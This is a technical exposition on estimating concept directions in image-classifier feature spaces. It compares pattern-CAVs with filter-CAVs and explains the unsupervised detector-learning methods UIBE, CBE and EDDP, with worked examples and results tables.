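The estimate now contains an unwanted component along d, proportional to η var[β]. Its size relative to the component along s is η var[β]/var[α]. A small leak in the filter can therefore greatly distort the estimate if the distractor varies much more than the concept.

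The detector from the previous section shows the effect. The table uses the detector's weights after each of the two training updates, rescaled so that w·s = 1.

| Filter | w | η | Cosine of w with s | ŝ | Cosine of ŝ with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one update | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 |
| After two updates | (1, −0.79) | 0.21 | 0.78 | (1.16, 0.20) | 0.99 |
| Ideal | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.71 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

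As the detector improves, its weights turn away from s while the estimate moves towards s. After one update, the weights happen to point exactly along s, but they filter poorly and so produce the worst estimate. If the distractor's variance were ten times larger, the filter from the second update would give an estimate whose cosine with s is only 0.83, little better than the filter's own 0.78.

The estimate ŝ always satisfies w·ŝ = 1, even for a useless filter w, because w·cov[x, z] equals var[z] by definition. Confirming that w·ŝ = 1 is therefore no evidence that either direction is correct.

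### Pattern-CAVs

With labelled patches, the analyst can replace the filter's output with the label t, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Let π be the share of positives, and m₊ and m₋ the average embeddings of positives and negatives. Then cov[x, t] = π(1 − π)(m₊ − m₋) and var[t] = π(1 − π), so the estimator becomes

ŝ = m₊ − m₋.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2025) calls this difference of class means a pattern-CAV and the usual weight vector of a linear classifier a filter-CAV. For the four patches, the pattern-CAV is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). It points in the direction of s, and its length is 2 because the signal value rises by 2 from non-sky to sky.

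The pattern-CAV is a poor detector. Its inner product is 4 with both the sky patch A and the non-sky patch D, so no threshold can tell them apart. This helps explain why Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found their pattern probe, which uses the same difference of means, less accurate than their classifier probe. Pahde's group recommends using filter-CAVs instead to decide whether a concept is present.

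Multiplying the weights w of an ordinary least squares filter by the feature covariance Σ gives the same direction as the difference between the class means, because Σw = cov[x, t]. Logistic regression and regularised fits don't guarantee this. When labels are available, computing the class means directly is simpler and leaves no regularisation strength to choose.

But the class means are only as good as the labelled sample. Under the two-part model,

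m₊ − m₋ = (average α of positives − average α of negatives) s + (average β of positives − average β of negatives) d.

The second term vanishes only if the distractor is equally strong in both groups. If sky patches were also brighter by one unit of d, the four-patch estimate would become (3, 1). In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, beards and neckties often appear together in pictures of men, and the CAVs for the two concepts are similar (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). Adding images of neckties without beards would fix this, but adding more images of the same kind would not.

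### How pattern-CAVs performed in trained networks

Checking an estimated direction requires knowing the true one. Pahde and colleagues arranged this by building three datasets in which they controlled the concept:

- In ISIC2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, they printed a timestamp on 1 percent of the melanoma images.
- In a set of hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, they brightened 20 percent of the images in one group.
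- With FunnyBirds, a program that draws synthetic birds, they made ten classes that each have one defining part, such as a particular beak, and drew all other parts at random.

They also studied three artifacts that ISIC2019 already contains: band-aids, rulers and skin-pen marks. They fine-tuned eight networks pretrained on ImageNet, including VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer.

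For each image, they took the true direction to be the features with the concept minus the features of the same image without it. They scored a CAV by its average cosine similarity to these differences. In VGG16, pattern-CAVs scored higher than filter-CAVs from a support vector machine (a maximum-margin classifier) at every convolutional layer on all three datasets. The filter-CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as the theory predicts. Pattern-CAVs were also more robust to having fewer examples and to wrong labels, and were more accurate than directions found without labels.

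The scoring method somewhat favours pattern-CAVs. The vector with the highest possible score is the average of the individual differences, each scaled to length 1, and a difference of class means is very close to this average by construction. The result is still valid because the average difference is a sensible definition of an encoding direction, but the size of the advantage is less informative than its consistency.

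Part of the filter-CAVs' problem comes from the scale of the features and would arise even without a distractor. If one coordinate becomes γ times larger, its signal grows by γ, but the weight that an unregularised logistic classifier learns for it shrinks by the same factor. For example, suppose the signal direction s and the filter w both equal (1, 1). If the first coordinate grows tenfold, s becomes (10, 1) and w becomes (0.1, 1), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20. In Pahde's experiments, rescaling the features before training brought the filter-CAVs closer to the true direction, though not as close as the pattern-CAVs.

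The group then tested whether the better direction matters in practice, starting with TCAV. A TCAV score is the share of concept images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score, so a score near 0.5 indicates no consistent influence. In a two-dimensional example where the classifier ignores the concept, the filter-CAV gave positive or negative sensitivity depending on the distractor's angle, while the pattern-CAV always gave zero. On FunnyBirds, where a network has to use the defining part, pattern-CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but filter-CAVs did not. For ResNet18, every kind of CAV gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

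In their last test, Pahde and colleagues removed shortcuts by fine-tuning networks with an extra penalty, the square of the class score's slope along the CAV, to teach them to ignore the artifact. They then measured accuracy on test images that all carried the artifact. Each cell below gives the accuracy without correction, with the best of four filter-CAVs, and with the pattern-CAV.

| Network | Brightened X-rays | Timestamps | Band-aids |
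|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.50 / 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.37 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.78 / 0.79 |
| ResNet50 | 0.48 / 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.83 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Vision transformer | 0.38 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.82 |

Correction with the pattern-CAV never reduced accuracy on clean images by more than 0.02. Correction with the support vector machine's CAV reduced VGG16's accuracy on clean X-rays by 0.09.

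The pattern-CAV helped most on VGG16 with timestamps, where it also reduced the share of the network's evidence that fell on the timestamp from 0.62 to 0.26. The best filter-CAV only reduced it to 0.54. The gains elsewhere are small. The group reports a statistically significant improvement in accuracy with the pattern-CAV in four of the eight comparisons with inserted artifacts. The choice of CAV hardly mattered for band-aids, probably because most of the networks barely relied on them.

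The numbers also depend on the fine-tuning setup. An earlier version of the paper, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) by Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, reports 0.50 for the best filter-CAV and 0.61 for the pattern-CAV with EfficientNet-B0 on brightened X-rays. The later version reports 0.75 for both. With ResNet18 on the same images, a logistic filter-CAV reached 0.74 and the pattern-CAV 0.67. Pattern-CAVs look like the better default for changing a network's behaviour, but a filter-CAV sometimes does as well or better.

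### Several concepts at once

Real features contain many concepts, and each acts as a distractor for the others. The EDDP method of Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore extends the model to

x_p = Sα_p + Dβ_p + c.

The columns of the matrix S are the encoding directions of all the concepts, and α_p lists their signal values in patch p. The columns of the matrix D are distractor directions, with strengths β_p, and c is a constant vector that all patches share. The constant does not affect any covariance, but it shifts the output of each filter w by w·c, so a filter can recover signal values only up to a fixed offset.

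Even with the exact signal values of concept i, the covariance estimator now gives

ŝ_i = s_i + Σ_{j≠i} s_j cov[α_i, α_j] / var[α_i].

The extra terms are zero if the concepts are independent, as an object and a color might be. But a patch labelled "car" is usually not also labelled "tree", so the signal values of car and tree tend to have negative covariance. The estimate for "car" then becomes the car direction minus some of the tree direction. Adding this estimate to a patch would insert some car and remove some tree.

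The bias can be large when there are few concepts. In EDDP's synthetic data, each patch contains exactly one of three equally common concepts. Each concept's signal value is drawn uniformly from 2.75 to 5 if the concept is present and from 0 to 2.25 if it is absent. Each signal therefore has a variance of 2.10, and each pair of signals has a covariance of −0.84, so the estimator subtracts 0.40 times the direction of each of the other two concepts. If the three directions were perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions would be 0.87. It would be slightly lower for a pattern-CAV, at 0.82, because a pattern-CAV subtracts 0.5 times each of the other directions.

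With 100 equally common, mutually exclusive concepts and perpendicular directions, the pattern-CAV's cosine would be 0.995, because the subtraction is spread over 99 directions that mostly don't reinforce one another. The bias remains serious if one concept, such as "wall", makes up most of the negatives, or if the other directions share a large component.

### Using only patches that contain the concept

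EDDP removes this bias by computing the covariance and variance only over patches where the detector finds the concept. Among car patches, "tree" is nearly always absent, so the switch between car and tree no longer creates a correlation. The remaining variation is in how strongly each patch expresses "car". Doumanoglou and colleagues call the resulting estimate the signal vector.

This still assumes that, among patches with the concept, its strength is independent of the strength of everything else. That is probably false for patches along a horizon, where more sky leaves less room for trees, so the two signal values can be negatively correlated even among sky patches. The signal vector for "sky" would then still contain a negative "tree" component. Leaving out patches on the borders between objects might help.

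However, subsampling also reduces the variance of the signal value, from 2.10 to 0.42 in the synthetic data, because the gap between present and absent no longer contributes. The unwanted component from an imperfect filter is proportional to var[β]/var[α], so the same leak makes that component five times as large. In the four-patch example, the subsampled estimator fails because the two sky patches both have a signal value of 2, so the variance is zero. A concept that the network represents as simply on or off would have the same problem, and the difference of class means would be the better choice.

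### Keeping filters from reading other concepts

Accurate filters matter all the more after subsampling. Each filter w_i should be perpendicular to every distractor and to the encoding directions of all the other concepts. EDDP encourages the latter with the filter-signal orthogonality loss:

L_fso = √( mean over i, j of [ (1 − δ_ij) w̄_i·s̄_j ]² ).

Here w̄_i and s̄_j are the filter of concept i and the signal vector of concept j, scaled to length 1. δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, so the loss leaves out the product of a filter with its own signal vector. The loss is zero if every filter is perpendicular to every other concept's signal vector. With three concepts and a cosine of 0.3 for each of the six mismatched pairs, the loss is √(6 × 0.09 / 9), or 0.24.

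Substituting the estimator into the inner product makes it clearer what the loss penalises. Before scaling,

w_i·ŝ_j = cov[z_i, z_j] / var[z_j],

computed over the patches that contain concept j. This is the slope of filter i's output against filter j's output. A "tree" filter gets a penalty if its output rises or falls with the amount of sky among sky patches. The loss thus pushes the measured signal values to be uncorrelated, which is part of what the estimator assumes about the true ones. If sky and tree really are correlated along horizons, a loss of zero would distort the filters. A low value therefore can't confirm that the independence assumption holds.

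EDDP does not estimate the distractors, so it has no corresponding loss. It relies instead on a term, described in a later section, that uses the network's own classifier.

### A test with known directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the estimator on data generated from their model. Each artificial image has two patches with eight numbers each. Each patch contains one of three concepts, and each of three image classes corresponds to a different pair of concepts. They drew three encoding directions and two distractor directions at random, gave the distractors strengths between 0 and 5, and added 10 to every coordinate. They generated 1,000 images per class and trained a small network to predict the class. The network averages the two patches and applies one linear layer, and it reached 96 percent accuracy on new images.

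They first gave the estimator the true signal values. With subsampling, the signal vectors matched the true encoding directions perfectly, while using all patches gave less reliable estimates. They then had EDDP learn the filters and signal vectors together without labels:

| | With the orthogonality loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of each detector with its concept | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Root mean squared error of signal values | 0.06 | 0.31 |
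| Signal vectors compared with true directions | Perfect match | Less accurate |

The errors are measured after subtracting the average signal value because the offset is unknown. Among patches that contain a concept, the standard deviation of its signal value is about 0.65, so an error of 0.31 is nearly half of the variation that the signal vector depends on, and an error of 0.06 is about a tenth. The detectors trained without the loss still found every concept patch because the gap between present and absent values was wide enough to tolerate their errors. Perfect detection therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter measures the concept's strength accurately enough to estimate its encoding direction.

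With the loss, the filters were also perpendicular to both distractors, although no term in the objective directly required this. This result is encouraging, but the distractors were independent of the concepts by design.

The experiment shows that the procedure can recover the right directions when its assumptions hold, and that the orthogonality loss helps it do so. The data satisfy every assumption: one concept per patch, a clear gap between present and absent, and independent strengths within each concept. Having only three concepts also exaggerates the benefit of subsampling, though the group's checks on real networks, covered in a later section, also support using it.

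The synthetic space also contains unusually few directions, five in eight dimensions, so each filter can be perpendicular to all those it should ignore. In some of the ResNet18 experiments, EDDP learns 512 direction pairs in a space of 512 dimensions. If the signal vectors are linearly independent, a filter perpendicular to 511 of them has only one possible direction, so it can't also be adjusted to cancel a distractor.

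## Learning detectors without labels by grouping patches

Training on labelled images can only produce detectors for concepts that someone has labelled. The alternative is to learn a few hundred detectors together from unlabelled patches, then find out what each one responds to. This requires a property of accurate detectors that a computer can measure without labels.

Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction (UIBE), a 2023 method by Doumanoglou and colleagues, searches for a set of detectors with sparse outputs, meaning that nearly all of them are close to 0 on any one patch. If there were an accurate detector for every concept in Broden, their outputs would be sparse, because a single patch contains only a handful of those concepts. A patch from the door of a red car, for example, shows a car but not a plane or the sky, and it is red but not white.

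Accurate detectors produce sparse outputs, but so might detectors that group patches by brightness or by position in the photograph. The approach also assumes that the network has already made the concepts linearly separable. It seems best to use sparsity to generate candidate detectors, which the analyst then has to check against labels or by eye.

### How UIBE sets up the search

UIBE learns I weight vectors w_1, ..., w_I, the columns of a matrix W, along with their thresholds. The output of detector i for patch p is

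y_p,i = σ( (w_i·x_p − b_i) / M_i ),

where w_i has length 1. The number M_i sets how gradually the output changes near the boundary. It rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of about 4.4 M_i. The patches with an output above 0.5 form the detector's group, and groups can overlap.

Rotating the directions can make the outputs sparser. For example, suppose the patches of one concept lie near (2, 2), those of another lie near (2, −2), and every threshold is 1. Detectors along the two coordinate axes both fire on the first concept, but only the first detector fires on the second. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, gives values of about 2.83 and 0 for the first concept and 0 and 2.83 for the second, so exactly one detector fires on each patch.

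UIBE allows only rotations, so the detector vectors w_i must be perpendicular to one another, and their number I cannot exceed the number of dimensions D. Doumanoglou's group always set I = D. Using fewer detectors would leave a space of directions with no interpretation.

UIBE also standardises each detector's values w_i·x_p by subtracting their mean over patches and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives them mean 0 and variance 1. All detectors can then share one threshold b and one margin M, so the method learns a rotation and these two numbers. Undoing the standardisation gives each detector its own b_i and M_i.

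The search starts from the layer's units, with w_1 pointing along the first coordinate, w_2 along the second and so on. Gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters for 300 passes through the images. The starting point matters because this problem, unlike fitting a labelled probe, isn't convex. Bau and colleagues had found single units more interpretable than random directions, so the units are a better place to start.

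### Sparsity and maximum activation

Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over several options. UIBE first divides each output by the sum over all detectors, q_p,i = y_p,i / Σ_j y_p,j, so that the results add up to 1. The sparsity loss is the average entropy over patches:

L_s = mean over p of [ −Σ_i q_p,i log₂ q_p,i ].

The entropy is 0 bits if one detector accounts for all of the output, and log₂ I bits if all I detectors contribute equally. With three detectors, outputs of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) have an entropy of about 0.57 bits, and outputs of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the maximum of about 1.58 bits.

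No label determines which detector should claim a patch. The gradient of the entropy H with respect to one output is

∂H/∂y_i = (−log₂ q_i − H) / Σ_j y_j.

Gradient descent raises the outputs whose share q_i exceeds 2^(−H) and lowers the others. For outputs of (0.6, 0.3, 0.3), the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and the entropy is 1.5 bits, so the cut-off is 0.35. The first output rises and the other two fall. The detector with the largest output on a patch therefore increases its share, and its weight vector turns towards that patch and others like it. This process forms the groups, and it is also why the result can depend on where the search starts.

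Entropy depends only on the shares, and this allows a useless solution. Outputs of (0.01, 0, 0) have zero entropy, although no detector fires. A set of detectors that ignored every patch in this way would have a perfect sparsity loss. The maximum activation loss prevents this:

L_ma = mean over p of [ −Σ_i q_p,i log₂ y_p,i ].

For the patch with outputs (0.01, 0, 0), it is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6. The logarithm makes the gradient large when even the strongest output is far below 0.5.

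| Outputs of three detectors | Sparsity loss | Maximum activation loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| (0.01, 0, 0) | 0 | 6.64 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.58 | 0 |

Because y_p,i equals q_p,i times the sum of the outputs, the maximum activation loss for a patch is its entropy minus log₂ of that sum. The loss therefore favors a large total output, but it is zero even when every detector fires at full strength, so the sparsity loss has to rule that case out.

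The row (1, 1, 0) doesn't fit the original argument well. A patch of red car should activate both a "car" detector and a "red" detector, but the entropy is then 1 bit, and the loss falls if either detector stops activating. The loss is therefore lower when a patch has only one label in total, even though the observation about concepts allows one label from each group of mutually exclusive concepts.

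Faint outputs also add a large penalty when there are many detectors. Suppose one of 448 detectors outputs 1 and the other 447 output 0.01 each. The faint outputs add up to 4.47, so the entropy is 7.9 bits out of a possible 8.8, even though only one detector fires. For the faint outputs to add up to just 0.1, each must be about 0.0002, which puts the patch 8.4 M_i below the detector's threshold. The penalty therefore pushes patches from other groups far below each detector's threshold, which should help precision and hurt recall.

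### Empty groups and arbitrary boundaries

If one detector fires on every patch and the others never fire, both losses are zero. The inactive classifier loss penalises detectors whose groups are too small:

L_ic = mean over i of [ (1/ν) max(0, ν − mean over p of y_p,i^γ) ], with ν = τ/I.

Here ν is the minimum share of patches for each detector, and τ is the sum of these minimums. With three detectors and τ = 0.9, the minimum is 30 percent of the patches per detector. If all patches go to one detector, the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

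The exponent γ, which is 2.5 in UIBE, makes weak outputs count for less. An output of 0.5 counts as 0.18 and one of 0.9 as 0.77. A detector can still reach the minimum share without ever firing. With τ = 0.7 and 512 detectors, the minimum is 0.14 percent, and a detector that outputs 0.1 on every patch reaches 0.32 percent. The sparsity loss has to discourage this.

UIBE originally allowed different minimums for different subsets of detectors. This made little difference, and in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens replaced them with the single minimum above. Their method, CBE, links UIBE and EDDP. When they tuned τ using Broden's labels, the best values were 0.9 for ResNet18 and 0.95 for VGG16.

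The inactive classifier loss was essential. Without it, the IoU scores of UIBE's detectors added up to much less than those of the layer's own units, for both ResNet18 and VGG16. With it, the detectors' total was higher than the units' for both networks, at every τ that Doumanoglou and colleagues tried from 0.3 to 0.9.

The last of UIBE's four losses concerns the margin. A detector can become confident about every patch simply by making M very small. A patch at a distance of 0.05 from the boundary gets an output of 0.51 if M is 1, and 0.99 if M is 0.01. With a tiny M, a boundary through the middle of a dense cloud of similar patches would still give outputs near 0 or 1, and the other losses would be content with it. The maximum margin loss makes this costly:

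L_mm = 1/M.

Outputs can now be confident only if the patches lie some distance from the boundary, so boundaries tend to fall in gaps between groups of patches. Regularisation has a similar effect on a probe trained with labels.

### Should the directions be perpendicular?

Doumanoglou's group considered three kinds of concept pair when they decided to require perpendicular directions.

They argued that the directions for independent concepts, such as "car" and "red", should be 90 degrees apart, because any other angle would create a false dependence. If the angle were smaller, some patches would count as red merely because they contain a car.

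An angle above 90 degrees would make sense for mutually exclusive concepts, such as "car" and "tree", but the vectors in a large set can't all be much more than 90 degrees apart. Three vectors can all be 120 degrees apart, while for 512 vectors the largest angle that every pair can have is about 90.1 degrees. The group's numerical search also found nearly perpendicular vectors whenever there were more than 64 of them.

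The third kind is concepts that occur together, such as "car" and "wheel". Their directions should be less than 90 degrees apart, and the group accepted that UIBE doesn't handle this case.

The argument about independent concepts holds only under a condition that real features are unlikely to meet. The four patches from the earlier sections are a counterexample if brightness, their independent distractor, counts as a second concept. The correct filters are (1, −1) for sky and (0, 1) for brightness, which are 135 degrees apart. A perpendicular pair such as (1, −1) and (1, 1) can still sort the four patches correctly, but the output of its brightness filter also depends on sky.

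The outputs of two filters are uncorrelated if w_i·Σw_j = 0, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. This condition is the same as w_i·w_j = 0 only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. UIBE's standardisation rescales each detector's output separately, so it doesn't remove correlations between the outputs.

The group also measured the angles between directions learned with labels. They used IBD, Zhou and colleagues' method, to train 660 detectors in a 512-dimensional space. The average angle was 85.7 degrees for ResNet18 (standard deviation 3.8) and 88.2 degrees for VGG16 (standard deviation 2.8). They took this as support for perpendicular directions, but it is weak evidence because random vectors in 512 dimensions also have angles close to 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The closest pair for ResNet18 is more informative, because its directions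 were only 45.5 degrees apart and a perpendicular set can't represent such a pair.

EDDP therefore first trains perpendicular, standardised detectors much as CBE does, then drops both constraints and continues training. On ResNet18, the first stage takes 500 passes through the images and the second takes 2,500. Each detector now has its own threshold and margin, and the maximum margin loss becomes the average of 1/M_i.

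### Two more losses for free directions

The old constraints also ruled out some bad solutions. Values with a mean of 0 can't all exceed a positive threshold, so no standardised detector with such a threshold could fire on every patch. A free detector can, because its threshold is learned without that constraint. If the minimum group size is low, the inactive classifier loss doesn't prevent one group from becoming huge. EDDP sets this minimum at 400 patches per detector on ResNet18. Broden has about 3.1 million patches at 49 per image, so one of 448 detectors could claim more than 90 percent of them and still leave 400 for each of the others.

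The excessively active classifier loss sets an upper limit ρ on each group's share:

L_eac,i = max(0, mean over p of y_p,i^γ − ρ) / (1 − ρ).

It is 0 for a group within the limit and 1 for a detector that outputs 1 on every patch. The analyst then has to combine the losses of all the detectors into one number. An average would hide the problem: if one of 448 detectors has a loss of 0.5 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.001. Taking the maximum gives 0.5 but sends a gradient to only one detector at a time. Doumanoglou and colleagues use a compromise that they call self-weighted reduction:

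R({ζ_k}) = Σ_k ζ_k^(r+1) / Σ_k ζ_k^r, with r ≥ 1.

This is a weighted average in which each value's weight is its own r-th power, so large values dominate. For the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.40. The self-weighted reduction gives 0.72 for r = 1, 0.86 for r = 2 and 0.90 for r = 4. For one value of 0.5 among 447 zeros, it gives exactly 0.5. (If all the values are zero, the formula divides zero by zero, so code needs a small constant in the denominator.)

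The second new loss concentrates the sparsity objective on ambiguous patches. In a plain average, a large number of patches that already have a clear owner can hide a smaller number that several detectors claim. Focal sparsity loss gives each patch a weight θ_p:

L_fs = Σ_p θ_p H(q_p) / Σ_p θ_p, with θ_p = 1 − R({q_p,i})^μ.

If a patch p is assigned equally to k detectors, R and every nonzero q_p,i equal 1/k. The weight is then 0 when k = 1 and approaches 1 as k grows. EDDP uses this loss in place of L_s.

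If one patch has outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and another has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), then with r = 2 and μ = 1, R is 0.89 for the first patch and 0.33 for the second, so their weights are 0.11 and 0.67. The plain average of the two entropies is 1.08 bits, while the focal version is 1.45 bits because the second, ambiguous patch has 86 percent of the total weight. The idea comes from focal loss, which object detection researchers use to stop easy examples from dominating training.

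EDDP limits most of the losses to target values instead of simply adding them up, and a later section covers how to set these.

### What each change contributes

Doumanoglou and colleagues added the changes one at a time, using 448 detectors for ResNet18 and 1,120 for EfficientNet-B0. They left out the term that uses the network's own classifier, which the next section covers. In the table, the diversity score is the sum of the best IoU for each distinct concept that the set detects, and the total IoU is the sum of the scores of all detectors, including those that detect the same concept.

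| Network and setting | Precision | Recall | F1 | Diversity | Total IoU | Detectors firing per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, perpendicular | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 26.4 | 54.3 | 2.25 |
| ResNet18, free | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 19.1 | 40.9 | 1.09 |
| ResNet18, free, focal sparsity | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 25.4 | 39.3 | 1.13 |
| ResNet18, free, both new losses | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 29.0 | 47.1 | 1.29 |
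| EfficientNet, perpendicular | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 14.4 | 46.9 | 3.36 |
| EfficientNet, free | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 13.3 | 19.5 | 1.29 |
| EfficientNet, free, focal sparsity | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 14.1 | 25.4 | 1.59 |
| EfficientNet, free, both new losses | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 16.0 | 28.7 | 1.57 |

On ResNet18, removing the requirement that directions be perpendicular raised precision from 0.71 to 0.88 but cut the diversity score from 26.4 to 19.1. Without it, detectors no longer have to spread over the whole space, so they likely crowd together and split a few common kinds of patch into fine slices. Focal sparsity recovered most of the lost diversity. Adding the limit on group size raised the score to 29.0, above the original 26.4, with precision at 0.83.

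These gains came with lower recall, which fell from 0.30 to 0.18 and then recovered only to 0.22. The F1 score and total IoU also ended below those of the perpendicular detectors. The free detectors are right more often when they fire and together cover more concepts, but each one misses more of its concept. The number of detectors firing per patch fell by almost half, so the pressure for sparsity probably explains much of the drop in recall. When several detectors share a concept, each finds only part of it, and merging detectors with the same label recovers some recall.

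On EfficientNet, by contrast, recall rose from 0.17 to 0.22 along with precision, and diversity fell only slightly before rising to 16.0. Total IoU fell from 46.9 to 28.7, a much larger drop than on ResNet18.

Total IoU fell while precision and recall both improved, which is odd. A detector with a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.22 would have an IoU of about 0.20, but the average IoU of these 1,120 detectors is 0.03. The two kinds of score probably don't cover the same detectors or the same patches, so comparing settings within a column is safer than combining columns. The group also reports only one run per setting, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

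Free directions with both new losses are the better choice for an analyst who wants to name as many concepts as possible and trust each detector when it fires. For ResNet18, though, perpendicular directions look better for outlining whole objects.

### How many detectors, and how large a group

Free directions remove the mathematical limit of I ≤ D, but the EDDP experiments stayed within it, using sets of 3D/4, 7D/8 and D detectors. The table gives results for one version of the full method at these three sizes, in order. A concept counts as found if at least one detector passes the 0.04 IoU cut-off for it.

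| Network | Detectors | Distinct concepts found | Precision | Detectors firing per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 384 / 448 / 512 | 197 / 222 / 264 | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.29 / 1.32 / 1.28 |
| VGG16 | 384 / 448 / 512 | 73 / 76 / 86 | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.61 | 1.17 / 1.35 / 1.43 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 960 / 1,120 / 1,280 | 107 / 118 / 137 | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.74 | 1.51 / 1.61 / 1.65 |
| Inception-v3 | 1,536 / 1,792 / 2,048 | 208 / 180 / 256 | 0.84 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 2.41 / 2.96 / 2.36 |
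| ResNet50 | 1,536 / 1,792 / 2,048 | 285 / 283 / 265 | 0.72 / 0.78 / 0.72 | 2.13 / 2.47 / 3.15 |

For ResNet18, a third more detectors found a third more concepts at the same precision, so 512 may still be too few. IBD alone covers 660 objects and parts. For ResNet50, by contrast, increasing the number of detectors from 1,536 to 2,048 added no new concepts, and the extra detectors mostly overlapped with the rest.

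Without labels, an analyst can't count the concepts but can still measure how many detectors fire per patch. A sharp rise in this number is a useful sign that the set has too many detectors. When the other version of EDDP grew from 1,792 to 2,048 detectors on Inception-v3, the number firing per patch rose from 2.19 to 3.98 and precision fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A sensible procedure is to start with fewer than D detectors, add more in steps, and stop when the number firing per patch jumps. Each size needs its own training run. Each main training stage took under 2 hours for ResNet18 on one graphics card and under 10 hours for ResNet50 on four.

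Small problems need far fewer detectors. For the network that relied on a "rook" stamp, six detectors in a 16-dimensional space were enough for one to find the stamp, with an IoU of 0.85. But the group already knew they were looking for the stamp, which made it easier to tell that six was a good number.

The limits on group size determine which concepts can have their own detector. EDDP allows 400 to 50,000 patches per group for ResNet18 and VGG16, 520 to 65,000 for EfficientNet and Inception-v3, and 920 to 75,000 for ResNet50, which was studied with a larger concept dataset. The upper limit for ResNet18 is about 1.6 percent of Broden's patches. A color such as black surely covers more than that, so it has to be split between several detectors or remain partly undetected.

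The lower limit matters for rare concepts. An average scene class in Broden has 38 images, or 0.06 percent of the dataset. CBE's tuned setting for ResNet18 requires each of 512 detectors to cover at least 0.18 percent of the patches, so a detector for a single typical scene would fall short, and the loss would push it to include similar scenes. EDDP's minimum of 400 patches is about 0.013 percent, which is low enough for a detector to cover a single scene. But such a small share requires large batches. EDDP's reference batch of 4,096 images contains about 200,000 patches, of which a minimum-sized group would have 26. In a batch of 64 images, the group would usually have one or none, so the loss couldn't distinguish a detector for a rare concept from a dead one.

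Anyone looking for an unwanted artifact should therefore first estimate what share of all patches it fills. A mark that appears in 1 percent of the images and fills one patch out of 49 makes up 0.02 percent of all patches. This is above EDDP's minimum for ResNet18 but only about a ninth of CBE's.

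## Using the network's own classifier to guide the search

UIBE's losses depend only on the distribution of the patch embeddings, so they can produce detectors that sort patches neatly by a property, such as brightness, that the rest of the network ignores. The frozen layers above the one under study, written f⁺, turn a feature map X into class probabilities. An analyst can therefore test which properties affect the prediction by altering X and comparing the output of f⁺ before and after. CBE and EDDP both make this comparison part of training.

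Doumanoglou and colleagues gave three reasons for using the network's classifier to guide the search when they introduced CBE. Directions that affect the network's predictions should be easier to name if the network relies on concepts that people recognise. The search might also reveal unfamiliar concepts or misleading shortcuts that the network relies on. Their experiments tested only the first of these benefits.

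### CBE removes the concepts it finds

Their example is a photograph of a park, which a network might recognise by its people, trees and benches. If the analyst weakens those concepts in the features, the classifier should become unsure what the scene is. CBE computes the signed distance d_p,i = w_i·x_p − b_i between each patch and each detector's boundary, then moves the patch to

x′_p = x_p − Σ_i σ(5d_p,i) d_p,i w_i.

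The factor σ(5d_p,i) is close to 1 when concept i is clearly present, so the patch moves back to the boundary, and close to 0 when the concept is clearly absent, so the patch hardly moves. For example, if the detectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a threshold of 1, a patch at (3, 0.2) contains the first concept but not the second and moves to about (1.00, 0.21). CBE's vectors are perpendicular, so moving along one does not affect the other detectors.

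CBE moves all the patches of an image at once and computes the classifier loss

L_cc = −mean over images of H(f⁺(X′)),

where H is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. With 365 scene classes, the entropy is 8.5 bits if all classes are equally likely. It is 1.3 bits if one class has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally. The loss is lowest when the altered images give the most uncertain predictions. A detector for something the classifier ignores can't help to lower it, because moving patches along that direction leaves the prediction unchanged.

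The table compares UIBE, CBE, and a version of CBE that uses EDDP's shortest-path shift, described below, in place of its own.

| Network | Total IoU: UIBE / CBE / CBE with EDDP's shift | Diversity: UIBE / CBE / CBE with EDDP's shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 60.9 / 69.4 / 67.3 | 28.4 / 31.5 / 32.2 |
| VGG16 | 47.6 / 49.0 / not tested | 11.7 / 12.1 / not tested |
| ResNet50 | 124.7 / 131.7 / 158.8 | 18.5 / 26.9 / 33.0 |

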